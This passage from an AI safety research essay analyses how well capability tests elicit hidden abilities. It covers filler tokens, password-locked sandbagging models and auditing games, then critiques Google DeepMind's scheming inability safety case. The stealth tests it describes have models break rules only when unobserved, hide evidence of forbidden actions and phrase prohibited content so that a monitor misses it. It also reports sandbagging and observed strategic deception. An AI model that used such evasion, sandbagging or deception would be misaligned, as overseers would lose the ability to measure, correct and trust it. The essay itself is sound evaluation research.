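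The effect of filler on DeepSeek V3 depends on the task. Greenblatt found no significant gain on his arithmetic problems, and the commenter who explained the mechanism had also tried filler with the model without success. But filler almost doubled the model's accuracy on the chains of equations in Brauer and colleagues' experiments.

Stronger models may not always benefit more from filler. The weakest models Greenblatt tested gained nothing, but *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions, with the smaller models benefiting most. The filler in that paper was spaces, dashes and similar characters. Adding more than 64 of the special tokens that developers use for padding severely reduced accuracy in all but one model.

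Filler can also make a model fail at a task it can do. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of multiplications right with ten examples and no filler. With lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler, it scored close to zero because it abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs. Something similar may have happened to Gemini 3 Pro on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, where repetition raised its score from 53% to 68% and filler lowered it to 32%. Greenblatt reports elsewhere that some prompts make Gemini models reason much more often, and he marks those responses as wrong.

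Baherwani and colleagues trained only one model, Qwen3-235B, and the training didn't solve the problem. Reinforcement learning made the model better at the tasks and gave it strong preferences for some kinds of filler, but having filler gave it no lasting advantage. Fine-tuning on examples also failed.

A new model can also raise scores much more than a better prompt does. Without filler, GPT-5.2 got 23% of Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems right, and GPT-5.5 got 99.8%. Testers can't start these models' replies either, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the jump. If the jump is as large as it looks, a failed arithmetic test could go out of date within a few releases, however good the elicitation was.

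### Whether deployed models meet such inputs

Users rarely add filler such as a count to 300 after a question, so it is reasonable to ask whether a safety argument should use the higher scores that filler produces. One reader of Greenblatt's multi-hop results at first mistook Gemini 3 Pro's 60%, which was measured with filler, for a score without it. Greenblatt replied that he had led with that number because it was the most representative for judging the risk from a misaligned model, which will typically have some tokens available for opaque reasoning.

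A good deal of evidence supports his view. Opus 4.5 did about as well with 300 words of lorem ipsum as with a count. A model can also write the text itself. Brauer and colleagues told a later model, Kimi K2.5, to write 25 dots or numbers before answering and not to reason in words. It complied in 71% of attempts, and in those its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with dots and 46% with numbers, though those attempts may have been the easier ones. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the user's request, so a model could get some of the benefit of repetition from text that wouldn't look suspicious.

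Developers may also introduce such inputs deliberately. Leviathan and colleagues suggest prompt repetition as a good default for models that aren't using reasoning, because it leaves the format of the answer unchanged and usually adds no delay. Baherwani and colleagues expect cost to encourage developers too. Computing over text already in the prompt uses current chips more efficiently than generating new text one token at a time, so a model that did more of its computation over the prompt could be cheaper to run.

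However, a test makes filler unusually easy to use, because the filler follows the question and the model has nothing else to do while reading it. An agent at work has to process the logs and code it reads, and nobody asks it how to avoid being caught. If it hasn't yet started considering that question, the text it reads is like filler placed before the question, which didn't help. Scrambled sequences also helped less than orderly ones in Brauer and colleagues' experiments, so ordinary text might help less than a counting sequence does. Baherwani and colleagues didn't test natural reasoning text as filler. Most of the experiments also gave the models 5 to 20 solved examples of the same kind of problem, which an agent wouldn't normally have.

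The doubt about using trivia as a stand-in for scheming also applies here. In reply to another commenter, Greenblatt accepted that the facts a misaligned model needs would be much more closely associated than those in his questions, so it may matter less whether filler lets a model make an extra hop.

The case for counting the gains is stronger for an inability argument, because the developer usually can't control how often a user repeats a question or how much text follows it. Repetition is also so easy and widely known that leaving it out of a test is hard to justify. For estimating how often a deployed model actually reasons this way, the plain prompt or a more realistic test is a better starting point. Testers could put the necessary facts and the question into a real agent's transcript, follow them with varying amounts of ordinary tool output, and require an immediate answer. If accuracy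 rose with the amount of output, the model's normal work would already include inputs that improve this reasoning.

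## Elicitation gains measured on other capabilities

Many techniques besides filler and repeated prompts have raised a model's score after a disappointing first test. Researchers have measured such gains much more often on coding, maths and agent tasks than on out-of-context reasoning. Some compare a model's score before and after improving the elicitation. Others deliberately hide an ability and see whether testers can recover it, which gives a rough estimate of how often testers miss an ability.

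### Gains measured in training compute

Ten percentage points can be a large gain on one benchmark and a small one on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains into the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain:

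compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to reach the improved score without the technique ÷ training compute the model actually used

A technique with a gain of 5 improves the score as much as training the model with five times the compute would have done.

Their estimate for Toolformer shows how the calculation works. Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Its base model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. Reaching its scores without tools would therefore take more compute than GPT-3 used, so the gain is more than 3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 1.5 × 10²², or about 20. Learning to use the tools took only about 0.1% of the original training compute. But Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, even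 though one of its tools was a translator.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, and the fine-tuning they needed usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues took all their data from other papers and don't have much confidence in any single estimate. They found smaller gains for CoT when they repeated the calculation with more recent models. Many of the figures come from GPT-3-era models, and developers have since built several of the techniques into post-training, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

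Many elicitation techniques work by putting intermediate steps or outside information into the model's context, so testers can't use them in a test that rules out chain-of-thought reasoning.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Can a no-CoT test use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on others | Yes, if the examples answer immediately |
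| Training to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | Yes |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | No |
| Toolformer's tools | from 1 to over 20 | No |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | No |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a maths benchmark | Only if the solutions are bare answers |

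The gain from solved examples varies so widely that an average over benchmarks would poorly predict the gain on a new kind of test. Davidson and colleagues suggest handling such uncertainty with a safety buffer, where developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches a level of capability they consider dangerous.

### Post-training, scaffolds and repeated attempts

METR (2024) measured gains of this kind on 195 agent tasks, such as repairing a faulty server or building a simple web service. In the same basic scaffold, the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. This gain from OpenAI's post-training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

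METR then tried improved prompts, more tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source agent scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

This suggests that most of the gain comes from competent post-training and that scaffolds add much less afterwards. But METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% may be too low. It also hadn't tried some obvious methods, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations, and it expected that substantial gains remained. Weak evidence from a more recent forum comment also points to a modest effect from scaffolds. The comment, on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, gives Claude 4 Opus's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems,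 as 67% with only a command line and 74% otherwise.

Giving a model more attempts can matter more than giving it more time on one attempt. METR's agents had stopped improving by their limit of 500,000 tokens per task. However, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that pretrained models can match or beat their own post-trained versions when a question counts as solved if any one of many attempts is correct. If so, post-training often makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and some of the ability behind METR's 30% may have been present in the pretrained model.

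In no-CoT tests where the answer is a single word or number, testers with access to the model's probabilities can read off how likely the model was to give the right answer, instead of sampling thousands of attempts. They still need to compare the result with shuffled answers, as in the two-hop experiments, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually be right.

The results on post-training are less reassuring. Developers work hard to make models good agents and good at written reasoning, but they have little reason to train them to answer hard questions immediately. A no-CoT score may therefore be closer to METR's 5% than to its 30%. The comparison isn't exact. The raw model probably did badly partly because it didn't behave like an agent at all, whereas a few solved examples often get a model to answer immediately.

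### Models with a password

A gain from better elicitation shows that the first score understated the model's ability, but not how far the second score is from the best the model can do. Researchers can measure that gap only with a model whose ability they already know.

Ryan Greenblatt, who later ran the filler experiments, worked with Roger and colleagues on *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For example, a DeepSeek coding model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as a model with 1 billion when the prompt lacked the password. The team then tried to restore the hidden performance without using the password, and used the score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

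On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering most of it took a few hundred examples on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which the models answered without chain-of-thought reasoning. The team suggests that a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

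MMLU is the closest of these tasks to a no-CoT test, so fine-tuning that is ample for a coding test may be far too little for n-hop questions. Too little fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the failures in the two-hop experiments with invented facts, because the models had hundreds of practice questions.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their own best, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, in which the testers fine-tuned it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On a task that required explaining the mistake in a piece of code, even good reference answers left a large gap. The gap almost disappeared when the demonstrations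 came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, so the style of the reference answers may have been hard for it to copy. Testers who use n-hop questions mostly avoid these problems, because they know the correct answer and it is only a word or two long.

Training on one area of maths also restored performance in the others. This often worked even when each subject had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject. Training on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective. For a no-CoT test, this is a reason to fine-tune on questions of the same form as the test questions, as the safety-case team proposed, rather than on immediate answers to easier ones.

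### When reinforcement learning worked

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden performance without demonstrations, using only feedback on whether each answer was correct. In one version, they had the model write 640 solutions, trained it on 64 of the best, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the lost performance on writing code and explaining mistakes.

Reinforcement learning did much worse on maths. The locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at maths, so it produced too few correct solutions for the training to build on. When the lock made a model produce random text instead of weak answers, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. The LLaMA-7B model that learned to review films in German was in a better position, because it already answered in German 9% of the time in an ordinary test.

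If a model never answers a two-hop question correctly, a failed attempt at reinforcement learning adds little evidence. When answers are short, a lucky guess also earns the same reward as correct reasoning, so the model may learn which answers are common instead of how to work them out.

### Later comparisons of methods

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, tested several elicitation methods against people who were trying to make them fail. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless given a password, and a blue team had to work out which two. Of these, Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges.

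Prompting was a poor way to recover Cedar's hidden performance. The blue team tried solved examples and sixteen system prompts, which helped Cedar less than they helped two models with no hidden performance. So testers can't conclude that a score is close to a model's best just because a variety of prompts failed to raise it.

Fine-tuning worked much better. Training on one correct demonstration from the test, repeated many times, fully restored both models' performance. The team did not run the test on Oak until after the game. A demonstration from a different task usually worked for Cedar, but training Oak on tasks where it performed normally did not restore its performance on the hacking challenges. Training the models not to refuse requests did not improve either model's performance. The blue team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, so these results may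 slightly overstate the gains.

Models that were not sandbagging also improved. After training on a single example, one of them gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, which the red team had not altered, gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. This made it hard to identify the sandbagging models, and even with fine-tuning the blue team classified only two of the five correctly. But the result for Llama 3.1 8B is useful evidence about ordinary elicitation gaps, because nobody had tried to hide its capabilities. A demonstration from a coding benchmark raised its reasoning score by the same 10 points, so the gain probably came from something general, such as how the model set out its answers.

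Training on a test's own examples can also let a model pass without having the capability the test is meant to measure. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could win by repeating the moves they had seen.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on locked models developed for *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison of elicitation techniques. Some had an ordinary password lock, which teaches the model to imitate a weaker one, and others had a "circuit-broken" lock, which disrupts the model's internal activity. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each lock on a pretrained Mistral model and on one trained to follow instructions.

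| Method | Password lock, pretrained | Password lock, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, pretrained | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
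| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The last row is the team's own method, which adjusts attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between positions in the text. The team compared the heads' activity when a model answered honestly and when it underperformed, then trained a small adjustment to each of the heads whose connections had weakened most.

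No single method was best on every model. Giving the model five solved examples scored highest on the pretrained model with a password lock and a close second to adjusting attention heads on the instruction-trained one, but it worked badly on the circuit-broken models. Fine-tuning the whole model did well on only one of the four, which seems to conflict with the auditing game results. However, the auditing game used whole transcripts of Claude Opus 4 solving a task as demonstrations, while Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice benchmarks. The weaker results on those benchmarks would fit the earlier finding that fine-tuning has more trouble restoring performance when the answers are short.

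The results also varied between runs and between models. In a separate experiment, the team used a prompt to make unaltered models underperform on MMLU. Fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B back to 64% on average, but scores had a spread of about 19 points over five runs, so testers who ran it once could have drawn very different conclusions. Five solved examples raised the same model's score from 27% to 73% but lowered a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's score from 24% to 16%.

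### From recovery rates to miss rates

Because locked models are known to have the ability, testers can use them to estimate a miss rate directly:

estimated miss rate = locked models that still fail ÷ locked models tested

To apply this to the Mistral models, suppose the pass mark is 50%, twice the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. Fine-tuning the whole model left three of the four models below the mark, so the estimated miss rate for that method is 0.75. With even prior odds, a failure after that kind of fine-tuning would raise the probability that the ability is absent from 50% to only 57%. Writing the start of the reply left one model below the mark, for a miss rate of 0.25, so a failure with that method would raise the probability to 80%.

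Trying several methods helps less when they fail on the same model. All three methods failed on the circuit-broken, instruction-trained model, so their combined miss rate is 0.25. Five solved examples, with a miss rate of 0.5, and fine-tuning therefore added nothing to what the testers would have learned by writing the start of the reply. If the three methods had failed independently, the chance that all of them would miss the ability would have been 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.09, and a failure on all three would have made absence 91% likely.

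These numbers depend on the pass mark. At 35%, fine-tuning a small adapter would miss two of the models instead of three, and adjusting the attention heads would miss none instead of one. A fixed mark may also be too high for a model whose ability the lock damaged, so it would be better to compare each model's score with the score it gets when given the password.

They also depend on very few models. In the auditing game, one demonstration restored both sandbagging models, for an estimated miss rate of zero. But if the true miss rate were 0.78, there would still be about a 5% chance of recovering two models out of two. Ruling out a miss rate above 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 29 successes in a row on independent models, and Cedar and Oak are not independent because both were built from the same Llama model.

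Researchers often report how much of the hidden performance came back, which is a different quantity:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score)

The miss rate depends on the test's pass mark, so recovering 80% of the gap in scores doesn't imply a miss rate of 20%. If a locked model scores 10% and would score 60% with the password, recovering 80% of the difference brings it to 50%. It would then pass a test with a pass mark of 40% but fail one with a pass mark of 55%. If every locked model had these scores, the miss rate would be 0% on the first test and 100% on the second.

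The share recovered can also exceed 100%. Oak gained 13 percentage points on the hacking challenges when given the password, but about 35 after training on one demonstration, 2.7 times as much. Either the password had not brought out everything the model could do, or the training had taught it something new. The score with a password is therefore a minimum for what the model can do, and miss rates calculated from it may be too low.

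### How far the results apply to out-of-context reasoning

Password-locked models are designed to show their full ability when given the right prompt, unlike most models that fail a test. Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons their locks may be easier to undo than a natural failure. The lock can be a simple rule about whether the password is present, while a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. The researchers trained most of their models to be good at the task before hiding the ability, so good answers may have been unusually easy to elicit. The models' weak answers also imitated good ones, which made them a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

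Some experiments support this concern. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning. A locked model improved slightly on two of four tasks when it was fine-tuned on the weak answers it was already giving, so its lock can't have been very strong. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* also reports that it was difficult to train locked models that could withstand even weak training methods.

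The same work also found that when a system prompt told a model to underperform, some kinds of training restored its performance by making it worse at following system prompts in general. Testers can learn very little from that result about a model that fails for a reason unrelated to its instructions.

For these reasons, miss rates from password-locked models are probably too low for ordinary failures, although not always. Prompt repetition showed that some ordinary gaps are very easy to close. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that sandbags strategically might resist training in ways that a password-locked model doesn't. Such a model might also reveal its plan by reasoning about it in writing.

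The failures in the earlier experiments on out-of-context reasoning had different causes. GPT-3 couldn't act on a description of a chatbot after seeing it in only one wording, and Llama 3 8B couldn't combine two invented facts after hundreds of practice questions. As far as anyone knows, no prompt would have recovered the missing performance. Changing how the models learned the facts did help, but none of the methods for unlocking a model was designed to do that. Recovery rates are more informative about two other explanations for a failed no-CoT test, that the model is sandbagging or that it is too used to writing out its steps.

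None of these studies hid an out-of-context ability and tried to recover it. MMLU without CoT comes closest, but many of its questions can be answered by recalling a single fact. In the small artificial task used by Greenblatt and colleagues, the model applies one function to a list of numbers and then another to the result, but it writes down the first result before working out the second. Asking for only the final result would make this a test of unwritten reasoning, although the model would be applying functions rather than combining facts about the world.

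A more realistic study could start with DeepSeek V3, which can often give a letter from the name of a capital or element that the question doesn't name, without writing the name first. Researchers could train it to fail such questions unless the prompt contained a password, while keeping its ability to answer questions about each fact separately. A second team would then try every elicitation method that a no-CoT test allows. Repeating this with many models and several kinds of lock would give a miss rate for sandbagging on n-hop questions. To estimate the miss rate for ordinary failures, the researchers would need models that can chain facts learned in one way but not facts learned in another, such as Llama 3 8B.

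## Google DeepMind's safety case from stealth and situational awareness tests

The hop test for scheming was only a proposal, illustrated with a hypothetical agent. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, published in May 2025 by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, contains an inability argument about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team wrote five tests of stealth, the ability to get round oversight without raising suspicion, and eleven of situational awareness, here the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on most of them, and the team argued that a model with such results is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming.

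The stealth and situational awareness tests are agent tasks, in which the model may reason in writing before it acts. They test prerequisites for scheming, not out-of-context reasoning itself.

### The claim tree

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, took the argument apart claim by claim, using methods from industries such as aviation and carmaking. The top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in a given deployment even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developers did not intend. Two claims support it:

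1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.
   - On stealth, the tasks reflect what real scheming would take, and the model does worse on them than humans do.
   - On situational awareness, a model that fails the tasks lacks the basic level, and the model fails them.

If the first claim is right, a failure on either set of tests is enough. In probabilities,

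P(can cause severe harm) ≤ *t* + P(has the stealth and has the awareness)

where *t* is the probability that the first claim is wrong. Suppose that after the tests there is a 10% chance that the model has the stealth and a 30% chance that it has the awareness. If these are independent, the chance that it has both is 3%. But the testers used similar methods for both sets, so a weakness in those methods could have hidden both abilities at once. In the worst case, the chance that the model has both is 10%.

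Much of the dispute is about *t*. For the first claim, Phuong and colleagues argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need the stealth of the best humans. Barrett and colleagues reply that serious damage doesn't require stealth. They cite the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty software update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

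Whether this refutes the claim depends on what counts as severe. The paper didn't define the term, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Google DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harms as those that "significantly harm humanity", which is a much higher threshold. The reviewers' other example, a trading error that cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below even their own threshold.

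Phuong and colleagues themselves conceded that an AI system might need less stealth than a person, because it can act faster, has more opportunities, and may work under weaker oversight. This concession is more damaging to the safety case, because a model could then be less stealthy than the best humans and still cause severe harm.

Barrett and colleagues also reject the idea that lacking one ability is enough. A stealthy model with no situational awareness of its own might find the details it needs in its prompt. If they are right, the developer has to show that the model lacks both abilities, and a serious doubt about either set of tests would undermine the case.

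### The tasks and the scores

In the stealth task "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model works as a customer support agent that has to resolve as many tickets as possible while following certain rules. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the highest score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules only when it is unlikely to be caught.

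In the situational awareness task "Max Tokens", a configuration file severely limits how much text the agent can output at a time, but the task requires a longer output. The agent can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes its own configuration.

The testers compare the model's stealth with that of human participants. They set a minimum pass rate for the situational awareness tests, which Barrett and colleagues say may be arbitrary. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that their human baselines are few and noisy. A model that matched those participants might still be less stealthy than the best humans, which gives the safety argument some margin.

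Google DeepMind has since run the tests on later models. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of thought in parallel, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the next generation.

| Model | Date of report | Situational awareness tasks solved | Stealth tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4, plus one assumed |
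| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |

The testers didn't run Deep Think on one stealth task that earlier models had solved. They assumed it would succeed, and its score of two out of five counts that task as solved. In the November results, every model except Deep Think had 50 attempts. With that many attempts, a low score is unlikely to be bad luck, although a model that failed all 50 could still have a true success rate of almost 6% (at 95% confidence). More attempts don't lower *s*, the chance that the setup itself hides the ability.

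### Why eleven tasks are fewer than they seem

Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks follow the pattern of "Max Tokens", in which the model must realise it has to modify a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers count about three distinct tests.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose a model that has the ability would still fail each task half the time. Eight independent failures would raise the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50% to 99.6%. If a single cause explains all eight, they provide no more evidence than one failure, and the probability rises only to 67%.

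Deep Think's scores suggest that a single cause is plausible. Google DeepMind reports that the model did reasonably well on tasks called "disabled tool", "read logs" and "approved directories". Judging by their names, the first two are the ones that don't fit the configuration pattern. If so, Deep Think succeeded at two of the three kinds of test, and all eight of its failures were on configuration tests.

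A model might fail those tasks because it doesn't understand its situation, or because it does but learned in post-training to leave its own settings alone. Testers could tell these explanations apart by adding a positive control in which the model has explicit permission to edit its configuration, or by asking it afterwards what stopped it from finishing.

The reviewers considered two of the five stealth tasks informative. In one, the model has to carry out a forbidden action and hide the evidence, and in the other it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system doesn't catch it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. It also did poorly on "Strategic Rule Breaking", but weak planning could explain that as easily as a lack of stealth. The reviewers thought its results on the other two tasks counted slightly against the inability claim.

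They judged that the failures moderately support the claim that the model can't reliably do these particular tasks, and only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. They gave no numbers because they thought the necessary probabilities were too subjective. They had set out to show that the system was unsafe, to guard against the developer's own bias, so their reading is deliberately critical.

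### What written reasoning does to the miss rate

If the model is allowed to write out its reasoning, the tests are less likely to miss the abilities they are meant to measure, because the model can no longer fail just because it habitually writes out its steps.

A model that can't hide its actions under these conditions, where it is free to plan in writing, is unlikely to manage it without writing. The safety case would therefore apply to both visible and hidden scheming, whereas the hop test is relevant only to hidden scheming.

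However, the tests have a miss rate close to 1 for out-of-context reasoning itself. Barrett and colleagues point out that a model could fail the situational awareness tasks because it lacks persistence, skill with tools or the ability to solve local problems. A model that chains facts silently but handles tools badly will fail almost as often as one that can't chain facts at all. Suppose the first fails 80% of the time and the second 85%. With even prior odds, a failure raises the probability that out-of-context reasoning is absent from 50% to about 52%. A pass would be just as uninformative, because the model could have written down every step.

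### How hard the testers tried

The agent ran in a scaffold that made it reason in writing and reflect on its work. Google DeepMind says this was meant to improve the agent's planning and its use of the context. The scaffold and the repeated attempts are the main elicitation that Google DeepMind reports for the suite. In its accounts of the Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro tests, Google DeepMind mentions no fine-tuning on the tasks, hints or human help.

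For Deep Think, the testers also looked for spurious failures by sampling transcripts from each risk area and checking them for faults in the test environments, partly by hand and partly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind found no evidence of invalid experiments. Such checks can catch a broken tool or a misread answer, but they don't show what the model would have achieved with a better prompt.

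Neither set of tests used exactly the model that Google released. Deep Think ran with a slightly different thinking prompt and serving setup, and the Gemini 3 Pro results come from a similar earlier version. Google DeepMind did not expect either difference to matter.

Fine-tuning would take fairly little extra work. In the experiments with password-locked models, one correct demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. But one demonstration of editing a configuration file would reveal the trick to the other eight tasks of that kind. Success after such training would show that the model can make the change, but not that it would have thought of it. Demonstrations from the tool or log tasks would reveal less.

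According to Barrett and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that poor elicitation could defeat their argument, as could sandbagging, better scaffolds in future or the model recognising the test. Phuong and colleagues still expected the conclusion to hold for a while, and applied it to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers object that the paper neither estimates the remaining risk nor explains why it is acceptable.

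The reviewers are less fair when they say that the tests mainly assess the model in isolation, since the model does act as an agent with tools. They could more fairly object that the test scaffold differs from a real deployment, where the model may have memory that lasts between sessions, access to internal documents and wider permissions. The model could then learn about its situation gradually, which a single-session test would miss.

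Written reasoning helps testers detect sandbagging because they can search it for a plan to underperform. Google DeepMind judged 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's output. That makes a written plan easier to spot, but ruling out an unwritten one requires evidence about out-of-context reasoning, which the stealth and situational awareness tests don't provide.

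### When a failed task turns into a success

Formally, the safety case could still hold if testers had elicited the model's abilities poorly on one task. A fourth success on situational awareness would still leave seven failures out of eleven. Even if the model turned out to have full situational awareness, the argument from stealth would remain. In the earlier example, the chance that the model has both abilities would then rise from 3% to 10%. If it turned out to have the stealth ability instead, the chance would rise to 30%.

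But the count understates the damage. If a better prompt let the model pass one of the configuration tasks, the same prompt would probably work on others, so the testers would have to rerun all nine before relying on the remaining failures. They would also have learned that their setup can miss an ability, which is a reason to raise *s* for the stealth tasks too.

Within three months, Deep Think matched human performance on "Strategic Rule Breaking", where Gemini 2.5 Pro had done poorly. It also approached human performance on covering its tracks, one of the two stealth tasks that the reviewers considered informative. By the reviewers' weighting, the argument from stealth then rested mostly on the model's difficulty in evading a monitoring system. Google DeepMind still concluded that Deep Think lacked the necessary abilities.

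Deep Think had also received additional reinforcement learning, so the gain wasn't purely from elicitation. But if parallel thinking was responsible, a scaffold that made Gemini 2.5 Pro compare several plans might have revealed the same ability in May. Rerunning that model in such a scaffold would help settle whether parallel thinking was responsible.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on many of the stealth and situational awareness tasks. It did much worse than the earlier models on a stealth task called "Oversight Pattern". The earlier safety-case team had suggested treating such a sudden drop as a possible sign of sandbagging. The drop could also have a more ordinary cause, such as a change in the model's habits or a scaffold that suited it less well. Either way, the low score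 on that task is weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro has less of the ability it tests.

### Whether Google DeepMind still makes the claim

In August 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that Deep Think "still lacks the competencies required" on both sets of challenges. A model reaches the relevant threshold, Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind used the same words about Gemini 3 Pro in November.

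Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness". It was therefore using the model's failure on tests of these abilities to explain why the observed deception was tolerable. This made the quality of the elicitation much more important than it would be for a model that showed no sign of deception, where an error in the inability argument may do little harm.

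The suite was only part of Google DeepMind's assessment. Google DeepMind described the approach as exploratory, set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for it, and considered its tests of AI research ability more mature. Outside testers also judged that Gemini 3 Pro probably could not cause catastrophic harm on its own by sabotaging AI research.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gave the abilities tested by the suite a more formal role. It turned the old Level 1 into the "Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level", with almost the same definition. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, the company treats the risk as acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. If a model reaches this level, the company will periodically assess the remaining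 risk, including the risk from using the model internally. The company may then accept that risk because of its safeguards, or because the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

The inability claim therefore still holds as a general rule, but applying it to a new model requires new tests. Google DeepMind says it seeks to use appropriate scaffolding and computing power in these tests. For its more serious "critical" levels, it also sets alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach the level before the next assessment. The framework doesn't describe an alert threshold for the stealth level, though one would provide some protection against under-elicitation.

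Google DeepMind's frontier safety page, which lists version 3.1, includes Gemini 3 Pro under its full evaluation results. Those scores date from November 2025 and provide little evidence about newer models, because Phuong and colleagues extended their own conclusion by only four months.

Other tests of Gemini have looked at what the models tend to do rather than what they can do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. Gemini also sometimes correctly recognised that a scenario was a test, a form of situational awareness that a model could have without thinking of editing a configuration file.

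Out-of-context reasoning would have mattered most for the old Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, which covered models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their written reasoning. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Level 2 because it had not reached Level 1. That inference is valid as long as the Level 1 result holds, but once a model reaches Level 1, tests that allow written reasoning can't show whether the model could succeed without it. Version 3.1 has no counterpart to Level 2, and it gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a safeguard for models that reach the new level. Showing that this safeguard would work requires a test in which the model can't write its reasoning down.

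## How evaluators record their elicitation effort

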